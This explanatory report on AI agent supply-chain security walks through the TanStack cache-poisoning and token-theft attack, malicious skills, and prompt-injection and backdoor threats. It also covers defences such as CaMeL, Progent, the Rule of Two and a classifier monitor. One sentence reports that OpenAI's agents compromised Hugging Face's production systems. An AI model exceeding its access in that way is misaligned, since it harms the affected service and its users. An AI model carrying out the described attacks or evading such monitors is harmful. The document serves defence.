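A problem skill here is one that deserves a closer look from a person, a much broader category than malware. The rates apply only to the pool of 276, so they cannot be used to estimate how many malicious skills remain on ClawHub. A clean result is still weak evidence that a skill is safe, because the reviewers wanted a closer look at 24 per cent of the skills that no scanner had flagged. At five minutes each, checking all 24,148 flagged skills would take one person about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

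Scanners are better at detecting malicious code than malicious instructions. Guo and colleagues tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They had generated most of the malicious skills themselves and kept only those that misbehaved when a real agent used them in a sandbox. The best tool designed for skills caught 98.4 per cent of the attacks that relied on malicious code, but performed far worse when the attack was in the instructions. Tools made for other purposes did not solve this problem, and one of them flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

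Detection rates also depend heavily on which malicious skills are used in the test. VirusTotal's rate differed by up to 66 percentage points between sets of malicious skills. It ranked near the bottom on the full benchmark but first when tested only on skills from real attacks. Most of those came from one campaign, which antivirus companies may already have known about. A vendor could therefore report an excellent detection rate that is a poor guide to how well its product would detect a new attacker's skills.

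Running a skill in isolation can reveal behavior that isn't apparent from its text. Zenity Labs ran the Paperclip skills this way and observed them fetching and running the credential stealer. But the test has to include a task that leads the agent to the malicious instructions, and the result applies only to that version of the skill and to what the attacker's server sent during the test. A registry that scanned the Paperclip skills when they were first listed would have been right to pass them. To catch the attack, it would have had to scan them again after every change, including changes to files they referred to.

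The kitchenware company can avoid most of this uncertainty, because a skill for answering complaints is only a few pages of text. Its developers could write one themselves, or read every file of an existing skill and keep their own copy that nobody else can change. Replacing other people's MCP servers would be harder, because the developers would then have to maintain the code themselves.

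## What do signatures, provenance records and component lists prove?

The kitchenware company can write its own skill for answering complaints, but it will still install packages and a model made by strangers. Software engineers have developed several kinds of evidence about these components that are much harder to forge than a download count. Each kind supports a fairly narrow claim, and people often take it to prove more than it does. In May 2026, for example, an attacker published malicious versions of 42 npm packages with valid signed records of where they came from.

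### Checksums and signatures

The checksums in a lock file are also called hashes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a hash 256 bits long, however large the file is. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer who knows the correct hash of a package can therefore detect any alteration.

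Checking a file's hash requires knowing the correct one. If the hash appears on the same web page as the download, an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. A lock file avoids this by storing the hash of the file the developer first received, but if that file was malicious, it will pass every later check.

A digital signature links a file's hash to the holder of a private key. The publisher keeps this key secret and lets anyone have the matching public key. For a file with hash h, the publisher computes s = Sign(private key, h) and distributes s with the file. The recipient recomputes the hash h from the download and runs Verify(public key, h, s), which succeeds only if someone with the private key signed that exact hash.

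A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file. Whether that person was the publisher depends on how the recipient obtained the public key and whether the publisher kept the private key safe. A signature can also reveal only changes made after signing. SolarWinds itself signed the compromised Orion updates because the intruders had inserted their code before the updates were signed.

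### Publishing without a permanent key

Trusted publishing, available on both PyPI and npm, removes the need for the kind of long-lived credential that thieves took from LiteLLM. It relies on OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm an identity to another. On npm, trusted publishing works in four steps.

1. The maintainer registers the repository and workflow that may publish the package. A workflow is a file of automated build steps.
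2. When the workflow runs, it requests an identity token from GitHub. The token is a signed statement of which repository and workflow are running, and it expires quickly.
3. The workflow presents the token to npm, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the maintainer's registration.
4. If they match, npm accepts the new version.

GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) said that these credentials "cannot be exfiltrated or reused". Less than a year later, the TanStack attack showed that malicious code inside a running build can take the token and use it before it expires. Short expiry times still help against a thief who wants to keep a credential for weeks, as may have happened at Cline.

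### From source code to an installed package

Trusted publishing also makes it easy to produce provenance, a signed record of a package's source and build process. The record contains the package's hash, the source repository and version, the workflow and the build platform. Npm's publishing program creates this record by default, except for private repositories.

The workflow signs with a temporary key. It sends its identity token to Sigstore, a public signing service, which issues a certificate linking the key to the workflow and its repository. Users therefore don't need to find and store a public key for every maintainer.

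Suppose the company's agent framework were an npm package published this way. Its maintainers merge a change into their repository, and the build platform fetches the source, builds the package and signs the record. Npm then distributes the package and the record. Before installing the package, the company's developers can check that the signature is valid, that the hash in the record matches their download, and that the repository and build platform are the ones they expected. The last check is easy to forget, but it matters because an impostor can have valid provenance for a package built from the impostor's own repository.

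Provenance would help against an attack like the one on LiteLLM, where the malicious releases bypassed the official pipeline. A stolen PyPI token alone would not have let the attackers produce a provenance record naming that pipeline. But users can reject a release for lacking provenance only if the project normally publishes these records, and LiteLLM began moving to trusted publishing after the attack.

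### The levels of SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for describing how well a project protects its software against tampering. Its Build track defines three levels of build security above level zero, each including the requirements of the level below.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build Level 1 | Provenance exists, possibly incomplete or unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source |
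| Build Level 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| Build Level 3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing secret out of reach of the build steps | Tampering during the build |

Provenance is much harder to forge at Level 3, the top level, than at Level 2. At Level 2, forging it takes a deliberate attack, but according to SLSA the attack may be easy. At Level 3, the attacker has to exploit a vulnerability, which according to SLSA is beyond most adversaries.

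A package's level does not depend on the levels of its dependencies. The company's agent framework could reach Level 3 even if the packages it automatically installs have no provenance, so the company would have to judge each package separately.

### How outside code reached TanStack's publishing identity

TanStack maintains open-source packages for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages. These versions contained a credential stealer that could also spread as a worm. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) confirms that the uploads used the project's legitimate publishing identity and that nobody had modified its release workflow.

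TanStack's *Postmortem* traces the attack across three trust boundaries. The attacker first got outside code to run in one of the project's own workflows. Anyone can propose a change to a public GitHub project from their own copy of it, called a fork. GitHub normally gives workflows for such proposals few rights, and can hold a newcomer's workflows until a maintainer approves them. But TanStack's workflow for measuring package size used the `pull_request_target` trigger, which skips the approval and runs the workflow in the project's own security context. The workflow fetched and built the proposed code, which meant running whatever the attacker had written.

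The attacker's code then saved altered files to the shared cache, which lets later builds avoid downloading the same packages again. It stored them under the name that the release workflow would later look up. The workflow's author had given the job read-only access to the repository to prevent harm, but that restriction didn't cover the cache because GitHub used a separate internal credential for saving to it. Two minutes after the cache was saved, the attacker removed all the changes from the proposal and closed it, so a maintainer looking at it afterwards would have seen no changed files.

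Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, and the release workflow started. It loaded the poisoned cache and ran the attacker's files. Because this workflow publishes packages, it was allowed to request an identity token. The malicious code took that token from the memory of the program running the build and used it to send the packages directly to npm. The workflow's own publishing step never ran because the tests had failed.

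TanStack considers all three weaknesses necessary to the attack. They were already well known. Khan had written about cache poisoning in 2024, and Cline's issue agent had exposed Cline's release process to an outsider in much the same way in early 2026.

The resulting provenance correctly named the repository, workflow and branch, but the malicious change in the attacker's fork had a false author, "claude", with an invented GitHub address. An author name in a code history is ordinary text, so without a signature it is poor evidence of who wrote the code.

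A valid record also remains valid after people know the package is malicious. TanStack could withdraw almost none of the malicious versions itself, because npm does not let publishers remove a version that other packages depend on. It had to mark them with a warning and wait for npm's staff to remove them. People could still install them in the meantime. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* shows that at least one software company was affected on the day of the attack.

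### Did the packages meet Build Level 3?

The malicious packages' signatures were valid, but the platform that produced them did not isolate builds as SLSA Build Level 3 requires. SLSA's maintainers say npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2, and that several reports were wrong to describe the packages as having valid Level 3 provenance.

Their defence relies on three prohibitions in the specification. At Level 3, one build must not be able to poison a cache that another uses, access the platform's signing secrets, or persist into the environment of a later build. All three happened at TanStack. A platform that enforced the cache rule alone would have blocked this route, because the attacker's files would not have reached the release workflow.

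This is a fair correction, because the isolation rules were in the specification well before the attack. But it is of limited use to people who install packages from npm, who can't choose which platform TanStack uses to build its packages. Level 2 still serves its narrower purpose, since an attacker who registers an impostor package cannot produce provenance from the genuine project's repository.

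SLSA's maintainers also acknowledge many limits to what the framework can show. Provenance records what the build platform observed, so it can't show whether the code that ran was the code the project's maintainers meant to run. SLSA doesn't cover the unsafe trigger in TanStack's workflow, and attackers can use such triggers to steal credentials without altering a release. Level 3 also doesn't protect against every malicious program in a build. A compromised tool that runs as a normal part of the release process, as Trivy did at LiteLLM, could alter the package before the platform computes the hash, and the provenance would then accurately describe a malicious package.

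Reaching Level 3 on GitHub also shifts trust to whoever controls a shared workflow, which developers have to run instead of writing their own. This is probably an improvement, because a few people can protect one workflow more carefully than thousands of projects can protect their own. But a compromise of the shared workflow could affect every project that uses it.

### The repairs on GitHub and npm

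TanStack removed the dangerous trigger from its build system and turned off its caches, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. GitHub has since changed the defaults that made the attack possible, which matters more for projects whose maintainers never read TanStack's account.

GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes the most direct fix. Since June, a workflow that an outsider can start can read the main branch's cache but not write to it. This would have stopped the second stage of the TanStack attack, and it appears to block the route Khan found at Cline. Build steps can still reach the identity token, so a malicious dependency in the release workflow could try to steal it.

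The standard GitHub Action for fetching source code also now blocks the most common ways of bringing a fork's code into a privileged workflow. Projects can opt out, and the change does not cover workflows that fetch the code by other means (GitHub, 2026). Pinning an Action to an exact version can hold back security fixes as well as malicious changes. The July update reached projects that follow a major version of the Action, but those that had pinned an exact version had to upgrade themselves. TanStack's vulnerable workflow specified version 6.0.2, so it would not have received the fix automatically.

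GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) introduces an approval step for releases. The pipeline uploads a finished package, but nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity. A maintainer can also forbid a workflow from publishing directly. TanStack had complained that trusted publishing offered no review of individual releases, which staged publishing now provides. With it, TanStack's maintainers would presumably have rejected dozens of releases they had not planned.

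An approver who is expecting a release is less likely to catch a malicious package, because it would come from the usual pipeline with valid provenance. The approver could notice a change made during the build only by comparing the package's contents with the source.

Since September, npm has allowed a package to have several publishing configurations, with staging as the default and direct publishing as an option. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) warns that these configurations never restrict one another. If a project adds a staged configuration but keeps an old direct one, the old one can still be used to publish directly.

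### Evidence about the source

Build provenance identifies the source, but the source may be malicious, as it was for the Tensorlake release. Provenance for that release would have been accurate but would not have warned users.

SLSA version 1.2 added a separate set of levels for changes to source code. A source attestation is a signed record of how a change entered the repository, including who was involved and whether the project's review rules applied. At the highest level, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to review every change to a protected branch. A user can then refuse any package unless it has both a build record and a source record that meets this standard.

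Such a rule might have stopped the Tensorlake attack, since a change made under one maintainer's name would have needed a second person. It would not have helped at TanStack, where the malicious code never entered the official source. Many open-source projects have only one active maintainer and cannot meet the rule. The kitchenware company's two developers could apply it to their own code, but neither could release anything while the other was on holiday.

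Few companies have time to check all these records for every dependency, so SLSA also defines a summary that a trusted party signs after checking the records. This saves a lot of work, but companies then have to rely on that party's judgement.

### Independent rebuilding

A rebuilder builds a package again from its published source on separate machines. Users can install the rebuilt package or compare it with the original. In the TanStack attack, a rebuilder would not have loaded the poisoned cache, so the two packages would have differed. As with diverse double-compiling, the partial answer to Thompson's corrupt compiler, an attacker has to compromise two separate build processes to avoid a mismatch.

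An exact comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same file. Many builds aren't reproducible, for example because they include the current time or list files in whatever order the disk returns them. All such harmless differences have to be removed before a mismatch can indicate a real problem.

Rebuilding from the public repository could have exposed part of the XZ Utils attack, because the release archive contained a malicious build script that was missing from the repository. Rebuilding cannot expose malicious code in the source or in a dependency that both builders download, because both builds would be malicious and identical.

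### An alert for failed runs

SLSA's maintainers propose a much easier check, in which a monitor raises an alert whenever npm receives a package from a workflow run that ends in failure. A failed run should not normally release anything, but both of the runs that published malicious packages in the TanStack attack ended in failure.

TanStack's timeline shows roughly how much this would have helped. The first packages reached npm at 19:20:39, and the run failed eight seconds later. The first outside report came at about 19:50, although TanStack reports detection within 20 minutes in its summary, and the maintainers began to respond at about 20:00. An alert could have reached them by 19:21, before the second set of versions appeared at 19:26. If the alert had also suspended publishing automatically, it could have prevented the second set.

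SLSA's maintainers think such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems generous, since the response began 40 minutes after the first upload and much of the remaining delay came from npm's rules on removal. The alert also depends on the attacker making a mistake. TanStack acknowledges it was lucky that the malicious code broke the tests, and a more careful attacker would have left the run looking successful. The alert still seems worth having, because it takes little effort and should rarely raise a false alarm.

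### Signing a model

Developers can sign model weights the way they sign packages. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that also hosts SLSA, published a specification for this in June 2025. The signer's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the method works with weights in any format. Signers can use an ordinary private key, a company certificate or a temporary key from Sigstore.

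If the signature covered only the weights, an attacker could alter the chat template and verification would still pass. Signing a list of every file in the folder prevents this, because a change to any listed file makes verification fail.

NVIDIA has signed the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. It is less clear how widely other publishers had adopted signing by late 2026. Signing one company's catalogue is a modest step, because the impersonation attacks described earlier took place on Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model.

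A signature protects against impersonation only if users know whose signature to expect. The person who uploaded the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with a personal key, and the signature would have been valid. A program that accepted only OpenAI's signature would have rejected it. Requiring the original owner's signature would also stop a stranger who had taken over a deleted account's name, because the stranger would not have the owner's key.

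Signatures also do not carry over when somebody modifies a model. Many people run converted versions that store each weight with fewer bits to fit the model on an ordinary computer. The conversion changes the files, so the original signature no longer matches. Whoever converted the model can sign the new files, but their signature does not prove that the files came from the original model. The kitchenware company could avoid this problem by downloading the signed original and converting it itself, which takes far less computation than training.

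Signatures don't show what a model has learned, even when every signature in the chain is valid. A publisher can sign a backdoored model, knowingly or not, and the signature would still correctly show who released the weights and that nobody has altered them since.

### Why a company cannot check a model by retraining it

Repeating a model's training to check its weights is much harder than rebuilding a package, which takes minutes. Missing data and training records usually prevent it, and cost would be an obstacle even if publishers released everything. Meta reported using 1.46 million processor-hours to train the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters. At an assumed $2 an hour, repeating that would cost about $2.9 million. The largest version took 30.84 million hours, or about $62 million at the same price.

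The result would probably not match either. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change the answer. In the usual double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. Training divides large sums among many processors, which may finish in a different order each time. Each small difference affects the next step, so the two sets of weights increasingly differ. Developers can force a fixed order, but this slows training and generally requires the same hardware and software.

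Comparing the two models' answers would not show whether one had been tampered with. Two honestly trained models will disagree on many inputs, so a disagreement is not evidence of tampering. The models could also agree on every input tested even if one had a backdoor, because the test might not include its rare trigger. If the backdoor came from poisoned training data, retraining on that data would reproduce it.

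Signed training records are a more realistic aim. A publisher could record the hashes of the training program, the datasets and any earlier model that training started from. These records would have the same limits as build provenance, but if someone discovered a poisoned dataset, users could find out which models had been trained on it.

### Lists of components

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. A typical entry gives a component's name, version, supplier, licence and hash, and its relation to other components. In the SLSA documentation's analogy, the list is the ingredient label on food, and the SLSA framework is the set of hygiene rules that make the label credible.

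Two common formats for component lists have added fields for AI, CycloneDX in 2023 and SPDX in 2024. A publisher can use these fields to record a model's type and architecture, training datasets, test results, intended uses and known limitations. SPDX also has fields for energy use and for whether training involved sensitive personal information.

Component lists are most useful after someone discovers a problem with a component. In March 2026, a company with an accurate list could have found out within minutes whether any of its programs contained LiteLLM 1.82.7, even as a dependency of another package. But the list would not have helped the company detect the malicious version beforehand, because it would have recorded that version under its correct name and number.

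What a component list contains also depends on how it is compiled. The malicious TanStack packages made npm fetch an extra optional component, which ran the attacker's code and was designed to then fail to install. Npm discarded it, leaving no trace in the folder of installed packages. A tool that listed only that folder's contents would have included the TanStack package but missed the component that launched the attack.

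Most of the information about a model has to come from its publisher, because nobody can read a list of training data out of the weights. Model cards indirectly show how much publishers provide. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that publishers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation. A bill of materials generated from an incomplete card would have the same gaps. The study predates most tools for producing AI bills of materials, so practice may have improved.

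A component list can have every field filled in and still be wrong. A tool can count the filled fields, but it cannot easily check whether the publisher has named every dataset. A tool that relied on the fake Privacy Filter's copied model card would have produced a detailed but misleading entry.

The kitchenware company would also want its list to cover the agent's tools, skills and instruction files. It would have to add the agent's permissions itself, because publishers supply evidence about the component, but the company decides what the component can reach.

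| Mechanism | Origin | Integrity | Behaviour | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | No | Yes, since someone recorded it | No | No |
| Digital signature | Yes, if the user knows whose key to expect | Yes, since signing | No | No |
| Short-lived publishing identity | Yes, it identifies the repository and workflow | No | No | Limits how long a thief can publish, but not what the package can reach |
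| Provenance at Build Level 2 | Yes, it identifies the source and build platform | Yes, after the build | No | No |
| Provenance at Build Level 3 | Yes, with much stronger protection against forgery | Yes, including against interference from other builds | No | No |
| Source attestation | Yes, it identifies who made and reviewed a change | Yes, for the source | Only as far as reviewers understood the code | No |
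| Independent rebuild | No | Yes, if the results match | No, but it makes reading the source more worthwhile | No |
| Model signature | Yes, if the user knows which signer to expect | Yes, for every listed file | No | No |
| Bill of materials | Only as claimed by whoever wrote it | Only if it includes hashes and the user checks them | At most, the publisher's test results and stated limits | Not usually |

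## How should access be limited when any component may be hostile?

Tests and signature checks cannot prove that the kitchenware company's components are harmless. The company can more realistically arrange access so that the possible damage from a component does not depend on whether the company judged it correctly. For each component, the developers can assume that an attacker wrote it, work out what it could reach, and remove any access it does not need.

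This approach limits the damage even when an attack goes undetected. Chu argues that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer, so a filter for hostile emails will not detect a backdoor in the weights. But a refund program that cannot pay more than £30 limits the loss from either attack.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and capabilities

The main ideas are about fifty years old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described how computers shared by many people could control what each program accessed. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight design principles.

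Least privilege means giving every program and user only the permissions their job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or attack and leaves fewer programs to examine afterwards.

Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. This requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request, and caution about relying on earlier checks, because permissions may have changed since. An agent's long-lived token falls short on both because the approval behind it may be months old and the service cannot determine whose words led to the request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions its holder is authorised to take.

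Two of the other principles also apply here. The first is to refuse access unless a rule allows it. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, perhaps without anybody noticing. Restricted pickle loaders follow this principle, but scanners that look for forbidden functions do not. The second is to share as little as possible between users, because anything shared can carry information or influence from one to another, as the build caches at Cline and TanStack did.

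Capabilities, Hardy's preferred remedy for the confused deputy, apply least privilege to individual objects. Saltzer and Schroeder call a capability "an unforgeable ticket". A program starts with no access and can use only what another program has given it. With capabilities, the company's agent would receive a reference to one customer's conversation instead of a password for the whole mailbox.

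Python cannot enforce access limits within a single program, so the company has to use separate processes. It can run the agent framework in a process that starts without credentials, and pass that process one email at a time.

### Practical limits and the attack steps they interrupt

In most of the package attacks described earlier, the malicious code had to reach a machine, find something valuable, send it out and use it elsewhere. Each of the following measures interrupts a different one of these steps.

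| Measure | Step it interrupts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Installing packages in a temporary environment without credentials | Searching the machine for secrets during installation | The package can act later, when the finished program runs |
| Installing only from an internal mirror of approved versions | Fetching a new malicious release or a package with an invented name | Somebody may approve a malicious version |
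| Short-lived credentials with few permissions | Using a stolen credential later or for another purpose | A thief can misuse it at once, within its permissions |
| Allowing outbound connections only to listed addresses | Sending out secrets or downloading more malware | Data can leave through a listed service |
| Separate identities for reading, acting and publishing | Moving from an exposed component to a more powerful one | An attacker can still misuse the identity they control |

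The measures work better together. A build job normally needs to contact a public registry, but if it installs packages from an internal mirror, the developers can block every other address. The malware in Microsoft's agent-framework package would then have had nowhere to send its stolen data.

Separate identities matter most where a component handles text or code from untrusted sources. The job that scans or tests a package should have no permission to publish it, and the job that publishes it should run no outside code. LiteLLM's scanner in effect had permission to publish. The two jobs also need separate caches, because an attacker can use a shared cache to move from one job to the other.

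Credentials that expire after an hour do little against malicious code that can request new ones. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request tokens "is itself a credential". In the agent-framework attack of November 2026, the malware tried to obtain new tokens as well as stored ones.

The company should therefore guard the right to request a token as carefully as a password. A job that installs or runs other people's packages should not have that right. A separate job can receive the finished program, request a single-purpose token and publish the program. On a cloud machine, the developers also have to block access to the local service that issues tokens, because a rule that covers only internet connections would not apply to it.

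Package infrastructure is itself a security boundary that needs protection, as a July 2026 incident showed. SC Media reported that OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems.

### Meta's Rule of Two

These measures restrict code, but a hostile email can misuse an agent whose code is sound. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simple test for such agents. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

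- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developers need another reliable check. The kitchenware company's agent has all three, since it reads strangers' emails, looks up orders, and sends replies and refunds.

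Meta shows how removing any one of the three properties could protect an email assistant. Without A, the assistant reads messages only from trusted senders. Without B, it works in a test environment with no private data. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft. An agent can also change which of these properties it has during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files.

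The rule is easy to apply but coarse. It treats access to one order the same as access to all orders, although access to all of them is far more dangerous. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and acknowledges that a design can satisfy it and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) separates untrusted text from the choice of actions more precisely. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with the remedy for SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input. Developers solved that problem by setting the structure of a query before inserting the user's text, which worked better than trying to recognise malicious text. CaMeL similarly sets the agent's plan before the agent reads any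 untrusted text.

Suppose a developer at the company asks an agent to send the March sales report to the address in Anna's latest email. CaMeL handles the request in four steps.

1. A planning model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts an address, opens the report and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs this program.
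3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the email to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, which the planning model never receives.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a security policy before each tool call.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the customer list as well, the program won't send it, because it has no step for that and the email cannot add one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this property control flow integrity, meaning that the planner alone determines which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions.

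An attacker who can alter Anna's email might still replace her address with another. The action would be the planned one, but with the wrong recipient. The labels address this problem. In simplified form, if the program computes y from values x₁ to xₙ, then

sources(y) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ)

readers(y) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ).

The result keeps a record of the sources of all its parts, and only people allowed to read every part may read it. A summary that combines a public price list with the confidential sales report therefore stays confidential. A policy can restrict the email to recipients who are allowed to read the report. The attacker's address isn't on that list, so the interpreter stops or asks the user.

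AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 tasks and 629 attack cases for agents that use tools. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues report that none of the injection attacks CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, so it costs more to run.

CaMeL does not protect against harmful text, such as a misleading summary of a poisoned document. The CaMeL paper also demonstrates leaks through side channels, which reveal information indirectly. For example, if a program stops with an error only when a secret has a certain value, anyone who sees it stop learns that the secret has that value.

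### What happens when the agent cannot plan ahead

CaMeL's small loss of usefulness on AgentDojo depends on the kind of task. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. It introduced a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this, with 560 attack cases. The tasks also include helpful third-party instructions, such as a shop's message to log in before paying, so an agent that ignores every outside instruction cannot complete them.

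In November 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, compared defences on this benchmark with two different models.

| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks completed without attack (of 60) | GPT-4o-mini: successful attacks (of 560) | Qwen3.5-35B: tasks completed without attack (of 60) | Qwen3.5-35B: successful attacks (of 560) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 282 | 41 | 180 |
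| CaMeL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progent | 3 | 66 | 4 | 510 |
| ROPE | 18 | 24 | 27 | 25 |
| Wang and colleagues' system | 28 | 17 | 39 | 5 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. The models were fairly weak, and a better planner might complete more, but the tasks require the flexibility that CaMeL deliberately removes. The result matters less for the kitchenware company, because its agent handles nearly every complaint with the same steps.

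Wang and colleagues achieved the best balance by having GPT-5 repeatedly rewrite the harness, the program around the agent's model, and building only on versions that remained useful. They also generated new attacks against the stronger versions and used the successful ones to guide further changes. Of the 82 new attacks they found, 43 succeeded against all four other harnesses they tried. Their harness is promising, but they developed it on the same benchmark they used to evaluate it, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

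Progent checks each tool call against rules, such as a maximum payment. The Progent paper reports that this cut the success rate of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test on a small open-weight model and found that the rate fell from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent. An attack designed to mislead Progent succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time. But the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45 to 27 per cent, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

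That is encouraging, since adaptive attacks had earlier beaten most of 12 published defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent security tools, caution that their attack may have been weak. Progent also did much worse on AgentDyn. With Qwen3.5-35B, more attacks succeeded with Progent than with no defence, an odd result that may reflect how the researchers set Progent up.

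Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen and has to anticipate what might appear, so its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. An attacker could still use a fake button or cookie notice to steer the system into a harmful branch of its own plan. CaMeL's labels are of little use here because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

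### Designs that assume an honest model

Most of these designs protect an uncompromised model from hostile text. Foerster and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot modify the planner, and Narisetty and colleagues exclude attackers who control the weights, so their guarantees do not cover a model with a backdoor.

| Design | What happens if the model has a backdoor |
|---|---|
| CaMeL, backdoor in the quarantined model | The model can return false values, but cannot add actions |
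| CaMeL, backdoor in the planning model | Control flow integrity fails, because the planner itself can write a harmful program. The labels may still block some data from leaving |
| Rule of Two without untrustworthy input | The protection fails, because the model has both private data and a way to send it out |
| Rule of Two without private data, or without outside effects | The limit still holds if ordinary code enforces it |
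| Progent with fixed rules | The model cannot take actions that the rules forbid, but can misuse permitted ones |
| Progent with rules written by a model | The rules may fail if that model has the backdoor |

CaMeL makes it harder for an outsider to trigger a backdoor in the planner, because a stranger's email never reaches the planner. But the trigger could also be a date or an ordinary phrase in the user's own request, so the company should put its strictest limits in code that behaves the same way whatever the model writes.

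### What human approval can add

Several of these designs ask a person to approve actions that the system cannot safely judge itself, but people approve almost everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93 per cent of permission requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97 per cent. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also tested what happens when a request is harmful.

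A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may do better with their own files. Still, the decline during a session suggests that frequent requests make people less attentive.

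The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Some probably disliked the approach and had no security concern, but they were at least reading the plans. This supports asking for approval less often, and only for decisions with larger consequences. If the company's agent handled 100 complaints a day with four tool calls each, requiring approval for every call would mean 400 requests a day, while requiring it only for refunds above £30 might mean five.

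The approver also needs facts from a reliable source. A request written by the agent could leave out important facts, as the summary did in NVIDIA's experiment with Codex. For a large refund, the approver should see the order, price and payment history directly from the company's records, next to the customer's original message.

Anthropic's alternative is to have a second model check each action. This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that its tools return. This prevents instructions in an attacker's email from reaching the classifier directly, and prevents the agent from persuading it to approve an action. In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, and 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per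 cent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In the later study, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Anthropic also commissioned a test of 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against three of its newest models with the classifier on. But the attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so the test does not show how well the system would resist an attacker who adapted to it.

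These are Anthropic's figures for its own product, but they are good evidence that a classifier can outperform a tired person at routine checks. The classifier can still misjudge an action, so it should not be the only limit. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, recommended using it in isolated environments, and Anthropic still advises manual review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

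### The kitchenware company's agent, rebuilt

In the company's original agent, one program holds all three credentials and the model chooses which tools to use. The company can now redesign the agent so that the model only classifies complaints, and small programs with separate credentials do everything else.

| Component | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework and its dependencies | Come straight from PyPI, can read all three credentials and can contact any address | Come from an approved mirror at fixed versions, and run beside the model without credentials or network access |
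| Model | Chooses tools, recipients and refund amounts | Receives one email and a list of that customer's purchases, and fills in a form with fixed choices |
| Mailbox | The agent can read all mail and write to anyone | One program passes on new complaints. Another sends replies, only to the address in the customer's record |
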